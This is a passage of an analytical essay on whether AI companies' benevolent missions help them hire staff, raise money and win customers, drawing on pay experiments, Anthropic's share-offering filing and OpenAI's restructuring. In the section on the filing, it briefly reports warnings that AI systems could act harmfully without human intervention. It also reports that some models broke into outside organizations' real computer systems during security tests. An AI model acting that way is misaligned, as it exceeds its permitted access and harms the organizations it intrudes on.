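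The Next Web argues that the mission matters more as pay rises, because once every company can offer millions, money no longer sets them apart. That may be true for a few hundred of the most sought-after researchers. The article says they also care about things such as computing power, influence over what the company builds and the freedom to work in their own way, and companies can compete on all of these too.

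Amodei seems unsure that the mission is what draws people now. He has reportedly worried that newer employees are joining for the wrong reasons, and that the prospect of enormous wealth could make it harder to keep people who are committed to the mission. His worry is reasonable, though many people mocked it online because his own company was paying these employees. Employees who own shares would lose money if Anthropic stopped developing AI for safety reasons, which gives them a reason to oppose stopping, however they felt about the mission when they joined. Amodei and the other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens that reason for them but not for their staff.

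Anthropic tries to deal with this in a culture interview that every candidate must take. One applicant told Axios they were asked how they would feel if the company someday gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* reports that other applicants remembered a more general question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue, and that interviewers don't follow a fixed script. Two former employees said the question hadn't always been part of the interview.

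The question is a good one, but candidates can easily give an insincere answer. Some pay thousands of dollars for coaching before their interviews. One person wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace forum, that their interviewer didn't seem to like their honest answer that they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero. If interviewers mark people down for this, they may reject honest candidates in favor of well-prepared ones.

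Candidates could give a costlier signal of commitment by accepting lower pay, as Zaremba did in 2015, but Anthropic's fixed pay levels rule that out. The company could instead let them choose between shares and a somewhat smaller amount in cash. Those who took the cash would have less to lose if the company stopped, though they might just be cautious and doubt that the shares would do well.

SignalFire estimates that candidates accept 95% of Anthropic's job offers. That is a high rate in such a competitive market, but Anthropic makes offers only to people who have been through an interview about the mission and still want the job.

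### Experiments on purpose and pay

Unlike hiring data, an experiment can isolate the effect of a job's stated purpose. Researchers describe the same job with and without the purpose and assign the descriptions at random. They have done this mostly with small online jobs.

Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, ran two such experiments. In the first, she posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do tiny tasks for small payments. Some workers read about the company's donations to charity and others didn't. All then stated the lowest pay they would accept, between 0 and 30 cents, for a one-minute job. The computer drew a price at random and gave the job, at that price, to everyone who had said they would accept it. Workers had no reason to exaggerate, since asking for more could only lose them a job they wanted.

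Among the 434 workers in the final sample, those who had read the message about the donations asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the others asked for 15.8. This 11% gap was only marginally statistically significant, and it came almost entirely from workers with perfect ratings from past employers. Without the message, these workers asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message reduced that difference by about 6 cents. This would help a company hire the best people for less, but only about 23 workers with perfect ratings were in the group that didn't see the message.

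Burbano's second experiment is closer to the AI companies' situation. A real startup advertised data-entry work on Elance, a website for freelancers, and told some applicants that it sought to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. It named no donations and made no commitments. Applicants who read the message bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average among those who did not.

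The sample was only 79 people, and a few very high bids among those who hadn't read the message account for part of the gap. When Burbano left out extreme bids and allowed for differences between the applicants, the gap shrank to around $30. The message also promised customers excellent service, which may have affected the bids. Still, words alone seem to have lowered what people asked for.

A survey after the first experiment suggests one reason. Workers who asked for less pay tended to agree that the donations showed the employer was trustworthy and would treat them well. Burbano points out that these were correlations, but they suggest that workers can prefer an employer who supports a cause they don't care about. Engineers might take an AI company's promise to benefit humanity as a sign that it will treat its own staff decently.

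Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, set up a real data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. The more than 1,100 people who replied each got an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour. Half of the emails had four extra sentences, which truthfully explained that some clients were charities, for example working to improve education for underprivileged children, and that the company charged them only what the work cost.

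The four sentences raised the number of applications by about 25%, while the extra $4 an hour raised it by about 32%. The researchers then hired a random sample of the applicants to record details such as potholes and litter from street photographs. Those who had read the sentences took about 15% less time per photograph and were slightly more accurate. Because they also worked fewer hours, they finished about 7% fewer photographs a day, but each photograph cost the company about 14% less.

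This supports Amodei's point about selection, since a stated purpose can change who applies. Reminders also helped after hiring. On alternate days the company told its workers that the day's client was a charity, and on those days they worked faster and took shorter breaks without making noticeably more mistakes. Hedblom and colleagues estimate that a company with at least 411 such workers could spend $1 million a year on good causes and still save money, counting only the savings from hiring better workers, minus the cost of checking their work.

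Data entry is very different from AI research, and nobody in these experiments had to give up a career or a fortune. Burbano's work and that of Hedblom and colleagues also compared an employer that had a purpose with the same employer without one, while an AI researcher often chooses between several companies that all promise to benefit humanity. Their promises could draw people into the AI industry from universities and other technology companies without giving any one of them an advantage over the others.

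A social purpose can also backfire if workers think the employer is using it to get more work out of them. Cassar and Meier (2021), in *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, found that donations meant to make people work harder could make them work less, especially when the donation depended on their performance or they didn't care about the charity. Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire* describes the experiment, in which about 3,000 temporary workers wrote advertising slogans and were then invited to write more. With no donation, 61% did the extra work, compared with 52% when the company offered to donate to Doctors Without Borders. The share fell further when the donation depended on workers writing the extra slogans.

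The workers were also less impressed by a company that donated after market research showed that donating would be good for business. OpenAI's early recruits didn't see Musk's email about the whole point of the launch, but Cassar and Meier's results suggest that some might have been less enthusiastic if they had.

A purpose might even make people behave worse. List and Momeni (2021), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired people online to transcribe images and paid them part of their wages in advance. Workers could cheat by taking the money and doing nothing, or by falsely reporting that an image was unreadable. Some of them read that the company would donate to UNICEF's education programs. In the working paper, which covers more than 3,000 workers, 20% more of them cheated when the company mentioned its charitable giving. The published version, which covers more than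 1,500, reports a 24% increase.

List and Momeni attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad. Cheating was most common when the company said it was donating on behalf of the workers, which made the good deed partly theirs. AI companies do something similar when they tell employees that their daily work serves humanity. This is weak evidence that their engineers cut corners, but a company shouldn't assume that employees who believe in the mission need less supervision.

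Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, doubt that the effect is general. They note that in an earlier version of List and Momeni's study, the effect was statistically significant only with the "on behalf of" wording, which real companies rarely use. In their own experiment, they hired people to leave five voicemails for market research and report the results. Burbano and Chiles secretly owned the phone numbers, so they knew which calls people had made. Workers who read about the employer's good works misreported 0.65 fewer calls on average, about the same reduction as from signing an honor code. The message didn't stop them from claiming bonuses they hadn't earned.

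Burbano and Chiles also surveyed about 200 full-time American employees about a similar situation. Reading about an employer's good works made people less likely to say they would lie to it, but only if they believed the employer was really doing good.

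## Does the mission help companies raise money and win customers?

OpenAI's first funders got little in return except whatever progress it made on its mission. Musk gave about $38 million, or 29% of the $130.5 million that OpenAI raised in donations. But when the founders launched OpenAI in 2015, they announced $1 billion in commitments from backers. Musk had pushed for that number in an email to Brockman. He thought $100 million would make them sound "hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't give.

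OpenAI therefore received about 13% of the sum it had announced. That was still a lot for a research charity with no product, and the mission was probably a major reason donors gave it. But it was far too little to build AGI. In December 2018 Musk, who had left the board, told his former colleagues that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

### From donations to conditions

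In 2019 OpenAI adopted a capped-profit structure to raise money from investors. The structure limited their returns, to 100 times their money for the first investors, and promised anything above the limit to the nonprofit. In the investment agreement, OpenAI warned investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit. It also advised them to view the money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could be sure what role money would play once AGI existed. Microsoft still invested $1 billion that year.

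How much these investors sacrificed for the mission depended on what they expected. Suppose someone invested $10 million and saw a 10% chance of getting back 50 times the money and a 1% chance of getting back 1,000 times. The investment would return $150 million on average without a cap, and $60 million with returns capped at 100 times the investment. An investor who thought only the first outcome was possible would expect $50 million either way. The cap lowered expected returns only for people who believed that OpenAI might build AGI and become extremely valuable.

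After ChatGPT's release, many more investors believed in OpenAI's mission, and they began to ask for changes to its structure. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, and the investors reportedly got the right to ask for their money back if it didn't restructure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and removed the caps on investors' returns.

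Keeping its old structure could have cost OpenAI $20 billion of funding in the SoftBank round. Some of the pressure to change reflected ordinary business concerns, because investors had an unusual claim on future profits that would have been hard to list on a stock exchange. Both sets of investors objected to the limits on their returns, but neither is known to have asked OpenAI to stop promising to benefit humanity, which cost them nothing.

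Anthropic also started out with investors who cared about the cause. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on the dangers of AI, led its $124 million round in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, led a $580 million round the next year. He supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. Investors like these may well have chosen Anthropic over an equally promising company with no interest in safety. By November 2026 Anthropic needed far more than they could provide. It raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public and another $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

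### What Anthropic told people buying its shares

A company selling shares to the public must tell buyers what could go wrong, and buyers can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is therefore a good place to look for ways the mission might cost investors money.

Anthropic tells investors on the cover page of its prospectus that its duties as a public benefit corporation extend to the people its conduct affects. Those duties are legally binding. Google also put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", in its 2004 prospectus, but Ortutay points out that the motto wasn't legally binding.

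Anthropic also describes how its mission could reduce its revenue. Before each release, a team studies whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks, and the results may lead the company to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) thinks investors should ask who could insist on a delay that would make the company miss a revenue target. He suggests that boards have the finance chief work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch.

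Anthropic could probably afford a short delay, but it might not be able to afford falling far behind its rivals. Mowshowitz calculates that it had about $131 billion on hand when it filed and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. Its existing models would also keep earning money during a delay. But it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some of those agreements require minimum payments even if customers disappear, and that a missed payment could trigger defaults on other agreements.

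Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that the share price would react to safety decisions that hurt profits, giving investors reason to put pressure on the company. The founders hold just over half of the ordinary votes, so other shareholders can't outvote them. But those shareholders can still sell their shares, which would make the staff poorer and new money more expensive to raise.

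Anthropic has already lost business by refusing to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon named the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports Anthropic's warning that the dispute could badly damage its reputation however the court case ends, and that customers might delay buying, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. The loss of the government's business is much better evidence of a costly commitment than any general statement in the S-1 filing.

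The risk factors that got the most attention are about catastrophes. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, that its systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that a disaster might cause more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. It also discloses that four of its models broke into other organizations' real computer systems during security tests.

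The risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public. The length is weak evidence of anything, though it has impressed many people. Mills also lists Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, with a risk section of 50,400 words. Warning investors about a danger makes it harder for them to sue over it later, so a company that cared only about profit would also have good reason to write a long list.

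Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, criticizes Anthropic for discussing every harm as something that might cost the company money. The filing mentions people relying too much on AI once, in passing, and never mentions people losing their skills. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else.

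That complaint is partly about the type of document, since a prospectus is meant to warn investors. But Delaware law also requires Anthropic to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, and Chakravorti says these reports describe effort rather than results. Anthropic therefore describes how it might fail investors in much more detail than how it might fail the public.

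### A big mission in a normal company's voice

Mowshowitz complains about the filing's businesslike tone and about how it covers the danger to humanity only briefly and in the passive voice. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the main sentence on the subject in full, and the wording supports his complaint. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", so Anthropic reports that people are worried without quite saying that the company is. Dario Amodei has been much blunter elsewhere, putting the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

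Anthropic is more direct in other passages, where it says that its most capable models could meaningfully help people who want to develop chemical or biological weapons. In an amended version of the prospectus quoted by NPR, it also says, without attributing the concern to anyone else, that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society."

Mowshowitz reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as using AI to build better AI, which Anthropic says it must do or lose to its rivals. He also concludes that Anthropic won't slow down on its own, beyond letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and that it wants any other slowdown to cover the whole industry.

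On the day the shares began trading, Amodei made a promise that sounds stronger. He said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control, and that it would not give in to business or political pressure. This doesn't fit easily with what the company told investors in its filing, that it must automate its own research before its rivals do. Both could be true if Anthropic expects to win the race and still have time to be careful. But an investor who believes the filing and a safety researcher who believes the speech could expect quite different decisions.

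### Do claims about world-changing stakes raise the price?

The New Republic called Amodei's essay about the dangers of AI a pitch deck, but the S-1 supports that argument better because it is a sales document. ABC News quotes Anthropic's prediction that AI will change the economy more than industrialization, electricity, semiconductors and the internet did. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) says that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point. A month before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) included a parody in which the company's possible market rose to $126 trillion, the size of the world economy.

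Warning people about the end of the world could help sell them shares, because shareholders can't lose more than they put in. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $100 trillion, and a 10% chance of doubling in value. The world's expected loss is $1 trillion. The shareholders can lose at most the $1 trillion their shares are worth, so their expected loss is only $10 billion. Their expected gain is $100 billion, so they should buy.

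The risk of extinction affects the price investors pay even less. If AI killed everyone, an investor who had bought supermarket shares instead of Anthropic's would be no better off. By warning of extinction, a company therefore tells investors that the technology is extremely powerful without giving them much financial reason to stay away.

The pitch-deck argument makes economic sense, but it's mostly about the claim that AI will change the world. Investors might believe that without caring about the claim that everyone will benefit. Looking at companies that never promised to benefit everyone, or promised it without committing to it, should show whether the promise is needed.

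Musk's company xAI kept raising money after it gave up its legal status as a public benefit corporation. Musk had set it up with that status in Nevada in 2023, with a stated aim of understanding the universe. It dropped the status by May 9, 2024, and announced a $6 billion funding round later that month. Musk had sued OpenAI that February, accusing it of abandoning its mission. Few people noticed the change at xAI until CNBC reported it in August 2025, by which time the company had raised another $6 billion. In January 2026 it announced a $20 billion round.

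xAI gave up its public benefit status, and this seems to have made so little difference that the news took more than a year to come out. It should have been difficult if the status had been worth much to investors. Perhaps they were backing Musk, whose other companies had made many people rich, and would have accepted almost any legal form. Even so, the case is evidence against the view that frontier companies need a benevolent mission to attract money.

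Meta's bond sale is weaker evidence. The company raised $30 billion in October 2025 while spending heavily on AI, but its lenders could count on its advertising profits, so they didn't need to believe that its AI would succeed or benefit humanity.

Anthropic's listing also tests whether investors care about the mission's credibility. By then, several prominent safety researchers who had been among the company's closest allies had turned against it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, and investors valued the company at about $1.76 trillion that evening.

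An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants a "race to the top", in which AI companies compete on safety and show that careful development can succeed commercially. The listing showed that Anthropic can succeed commercially, but it's less clear that the buyers were rewarding carefulness, since they were also buying some of the best models in the world.

### What investors pay for a public benefit corporation

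Ortutay reports that shareholders generally don't prefer public benefit corporations, because the form gives the board more power. Axios raised the possibility of a discount on Anthropic's shares, and thought the company's legal status mattered more than Google's old motto or OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

Research hasn't settled whether investors pay less for shares in public benefit corporations. *The Future or Fancy?* (2021), by the legal scholars Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon, examined early investments in these companies and found that ordinary venture capital firms, which invest to make money, were funding them at material rates. So the form doesn't deter such investors, though they might still pay a little less for the shares. That would be hard to detect because companies choose the form themselves, and a founder who chooses it may also run the business differently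 or sell to customers who like it.

Public markets don't offer many comparisons either. The listed public benefit corporations include the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems, all much smaller than Anthropic. Veeva is the most useful comparison because it went public as an ordinary company in 2013 and converted in 2021. Its shareholders approved the change, so they evidently didn't expect it to cost them much.

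Analysts have considered governance when assessing Anthropic, but it doesn't have a large effect on their ratings. PitchBook (2026), a report from a firm that tracks private investments, gave the company 8.2 out of 10 before the S-1 came out. Governance made up 20% of the score and revenue quality 25%. Lowering the governance rating from 8 to 5 would have reduced the total by only 0.6 points.

No one will be able to detect a modest discount in Anthropic's share price any time soon. Within nine days of listing, the company's value fell from $1.76 trillion to closer to $1 trillion, while its mission and legal form stayed the same. Movements that large would hide a discount of 5% or even 10%.

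Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, argues that a listed Anthropic will answer to its shareholders "first and foremost". This is wrong about the law on public benefit corporations, but it could easily prove right in practice if the directors always decide that the shareholders' interests weigh more.

### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI also filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but in September Altman told Fortune that it wouldn't list that year. "Given everything happening with safety", he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) also reports him saying that OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and on working with governments, and felt no pressure to list.

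Giving up or postponing tens of billions of dollars for safety would make OpenAI's commitment to its mission more credible. But Altman had reportedly already turned down an earlier stock market listing at a lower price because he wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had separately told staff that the company would list in 2027 or sooner. *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) gives valuation, readiness and safety as explanations for the delay.

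All three explanations could be true. The safety explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI had wanted to go public in 2026 and then changed its mind, but there is little sign of that. A company that cared only about money might also have waited for a better price.

In an interview with Vanity Fair, Altman said that if the mission and shareholders' returns ever conflicted, the mission would win. Asked what would happen if OpenAI missed its profit targets and the share price dropped, he answered, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." He also said OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. Investors can't check this yet, because nobody outside the company knows how fast it could have grown.

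Altman has almost nothing to lose from a falling share price, since he told Vanity Fair that his only stake in OpenAI is a tiny, indirect one through an old Y Combinator investment. By Hansmann's reasoning about nonprofits, this should make people trust him more, because he can't get rich by cutting corners. But Altman called having no stake a "big trust-destroying thing" and, according to Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, regrets not taking the shares.

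Altman's explanation is that most people don't think about the world that way. If they can't see how someone benefits financially, they look for another motive, as the interviewer did by asking whether he did it for power. He said that this "would be closer to true", and that he wanted the most interesting and impactful job in the world. Giving up money therefore doesn't reassure people who worry about other motives, such as power.

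### What customers buy

Anthropic gets about 80% of its revenue from businesses, and Ortutay says it courts them by emphasizing safety. Some customers seem to care about safety. For a 2024 report, Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 600 people who make technology decisions at American companies. Among companies that had switched AI models, 46% gave security and safety as a reason, 44% gave price and 42% gave performance.

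But "security and safety" could refer to a bank's worry about leaking its customers' records or a charity's worry about human extinction. Most businesses probably have the first kind of worry. The mission might still help Anthropic win their business if they assume that a company so concerned about humanity will also be careful with their data. Burbano's workers seem to have reasoned similarly when they took an employer's donations as a sign that it would treat them well.

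Customers can also test the product for themselves, so the mission has less influence on what they buy. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a disappointing result by its own standards. Mowshowitz attributes this largely to the practical quality of its models, which slipped for a time compared with its rivals' models. People disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Friar said that OpenAI's revenue from businesses grew 32% between June and July. Anthropic's growth slowed even though it had the same reputation for safety as before.

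Customers also care about cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes companies realizing how much they were spending on Claude. It cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% of respondents reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. A supplier's good intentions are unlikely to keep a company paying if it is unhappy with the bill.

Existing customers have nevertheless been spending more each year. PitchBook estimated in June that a group of Anthropic customers who had spent $1 million in one year would spend at least $1.4 million the next, even after counting those who left. This could reflect trust, but spending also grows when a tool improves and people find more uses for it.

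Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand and advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow its releases or limit how it sells its best models. A reputation for safety can attract some customers while causing problems for others. After the Pentagon dispute, Claude rose in the app charts, even as Anthropic warned that business customers might hesitate. People who admired the company's stand could easily download a free app, but defense contractors could put their government work at risk by using Claude.

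## What happened to OpenAI's mission as its legal form changed?

OpenAI began as a charity, took on investors in 2019 under a cap on their returns, and became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2025. Before becoming a PBC, it announced a plan to end the charity's control of the business, then dropped the plan after two state attorneys general stepped in. OpenAI promised to benefit humanity throughout, but the changes in its legal form altered who could hold it to that promise and who would get the money.

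### The charity and its Charter

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware on December 8, 2015, the day Musk sent Altman his new opening for the launch announcement. The certificate of incorporation, attached to the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that OpenAI sent to California's charity regulator, was more modest than the announcement. OpenAI's stated purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology would "benefit the public", and OpenAI would try to make it open source "when applicable". The certificate doesn't mention humanity or AGI.

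The strictest terms are about money. OpenAI may not operate for anyone's private gain, its property is permanently dedicated to its purpose, and if it closes, its remaining assets must go to another charity or to the government. Hansmann thought terms like these gave people a reason to trust nonprofits.

*AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) says OpenAI started with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but that wording comes from the 2018 Charter. OpenAI also put it in an amended certificate.

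The Charter did not change OpenAI's finances or who controlled it. But in it OpenAI said that it expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimize conflicts of interest among its staff and stakeholders. So a year before they took on investors, its leaders had foreseen that the need for money could create such conflicts.

### The capped profit

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors. It said that the most impressive AI systems used the most computing power, and that it would need to spend billions of dollars. Altman later said OpenAI had "tried and failed enough to raise the money as a nonprofit".

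OpenAI said it was committed to the mission "legally and personally", however the world changed. Besides the cap on returns, *Not for Private Gain* lists three safeguards behind this promise:

- The charity's board controlled the subsidiary.
- Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake.
- Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

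Altman described this structure to Congress in May 2023 and added that the charity would govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology didn't extend to AGI, so OpenAI could in principle have built AGI and decided not to sell it. Investors were paying for a share in everything except AGI, which was the focus of OpenAI's mission.

OpenAI's contract with investors, the *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), allowed the company to spend all its cash on research without owing them anything.

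These were much costlier promises than a mission statement, at least on paper and as long as OpenAI couldn't easily get out of them.

### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the charity's board exercised its right to fire Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

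The directors had a point, because their duty was to humanity and the Charter allowed for OpenAI to fulfil its mission through someone else's work. But few employees wanted to give up their jobs and shares for that reading of the Charter, and Reuters reported that investors were considering suing the board. Altman returned as CEO within five days, and three of the four directors who had fired him left the board.

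OpenAI's mission and legal structure were the same after the crisis as before it. The charity could still fire the chief executive, but everyone now knew that the staff could leave and that Microsoft would hire them. The crisis is better evidence of who held power at OpenAI than of anyone's sincerity about the mission, because the board's stated complaint was about the chief executive's candor rather than a choice between mission and profit.

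### The sentence in the tax filings

An American charity must describe its mission on its yearly tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether the charity still deserves its exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's descriptions from different years.

| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Its goal is to advance "digital intelligence" in whatever way will probably do the most good for "humanity as a whole", and it is "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wants to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly. |
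| 2018 | Drops the promise to share its plans and to work as part of a larger community |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | Its mission is now to build general-purpose AI that "benefits humanity", and it will develop safe AI itself instead of helping the world do so |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2023 | No change |
| 2024 | Replaces everything with one sentence: its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

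Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed that "safely" had been dropped from the mission statement and linked the change to OpenAI's turn toward profit. The word had appeared only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, although all the versions before 2024 mentioned safe AI somewhere. Fortune (2026) reported incorrectly that "safely" had appeared in every earlier filing.

The missing word "safely" is weaker evidence than it seems. The new mission statement is almost the same as the sentence in the 2018 Charter, so OpenAI may have replaced a long description with its standard one. The filing covers 2024, but OpenAI released it in November 2025, just after agreeing to legal duties on safety that were stricter than any the word "safely" had imposed.

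The removal of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" matters more. In 2016 the phrase accurately described a charity living on donations. It became doubtful in 2019, when OpenAI took money from investors who hoped for returns of up to 100 times what they put in, yet OpenAI repeated it for several more years. By the time OpenAI filed the new version, its directors had a legal duty to consider shareholders' returns, so deleting the phrase made the filing more accurate. The filings show that OpenAI changed its description to fit what it had become, but not who chose the words or why.

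### The plan to end the charity's control

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would "run and control" its business. The charity would receive shares and use its wealth for projects in areas such as health care, education and science. Investors wanted a simpler structure, and OpenAI presented the change as a way to advance the mission. According to press reports, the charity's shares might be worth about $30 billion, between 9% and 19% of the company.

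The charity would have become very rich but lost its say over how OpenAI built AI. Altman had told Congress 19 months earlier that the existing safeguards kept OpenAI focused on its mission. *Not for Private Gain* asked why those safeguards had since become obstacles to the mission, and argued that no amount of money could serve the charity's purpose better than control of a leading AI company.

OpenAI's best defense of its restructuring is that control of a company is worth little if the company can't afford to compete. According to The Decoder (2026), its lawyers later argued in court that it had to restructure to keep up with Google DeepMind in an expensive race. But this defense assumes that OpenAI must be among the leaders for its mission to succeed. The Charter says so too, but it also says OpenAI can fulfill the mission by helping others achieve it.

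Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing OpenAI's plans in October 2024. As the state's chief legal officer, she represented the people the charity was supposed to benefit, in this case all of humanity. Jennings hired her own financial adviser and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. After what her office called "engagement and prompting" from both attorneys general, OpenAI announced on May 5, 2025 that the charity would stay in control.

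OpenAI admitted no fault. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta that it had met its legal obligations and would continue to do so, and that many of its critics' arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

The charity's control after May 2025 is weak evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, because OpenAI had earlier chosen to give that control up. Keeping the charity in charge may also have helped the business. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the charity, which could help OpenAI fend off an unsolicited takeover bid from Musk.

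### The attorneys general's conditions

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025. The restructuring removed the caps on investors' returns, and the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, a stake worth about $130 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by some of the plan's leading critics, compares the new structure with the old one.

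| | Capped profit, 2019–2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charity's power | Managed the business | A minority shareholder's vote | Appoints and can remove directors; can veto safety and security decisions |
| When profit and mission conflict | Mission first | Directors balance them, at best | Mission alone on safety and security; otherwise directors balance them |
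| The charity's money | About 2% of the shares, plus everything above the caps | Roughly 9–19% of the shares | 26% of the shares, plus a right to more if the price rises tenfold |
| Control of AGI | The charity | The company | The company, subject to the charity's safety veto |
| Promise to stop competing and help a safer rival | In force | Not mentioned | In force through the Charter, but not in the company's certificate |

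The most unusual condition is that OpenAI's directors, unlike those of a normal PBC, must consider only the mission when they decide about safety and security. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even if it meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the company's board but isn't a member of it.

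The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a yearly public report on the company's progress toward its mission. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control. The state can hire experts to review the change and bill the Foundation for them.

The first of several weak points in the conditions is that nearly all the directors sit on both boards. A director who helps set a sales target may also have to decide whether to block, in humanity's interest, the product that would meet it. California's remedy is annual training on the directors' separate duties, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

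Shareholders can also remove directors with a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's own 26% stake makes such a vote harder to win.

The Foundation can appoint the company's directors and veto changes to the company's mission only while it holds a special class of stock, called Class N. The Foundation's board can decide to give up that stock.

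Not For Private Gain also warns that the Foundation's right to extra shares could make it favor speed when the public needs caution. The Foundation gets those shares only if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. At the October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, a tenfold rise would make the company worth around $5 trillion, assuming it issued no new shares. The charity would also have gained from enormous success under the old structure, since it owned everything above the caps, but it had no deadline.

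The mission comes first only in decisions about safety and security. Directors can weigh profits against it when they decide on lobbying, prices or who gets access to the technology, all of which strongly affect whether everyone benefits. The charity also lost its right to govern AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology now cover AGI, although Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

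The critics called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still thought that restructuring plainly didn't advance the mission. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The charity's board did overrule the business in November 2023, but the directors lost the dispute that followed, which tends to support Weissman's view.

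### Musk's lawsuit and Brockman's journal

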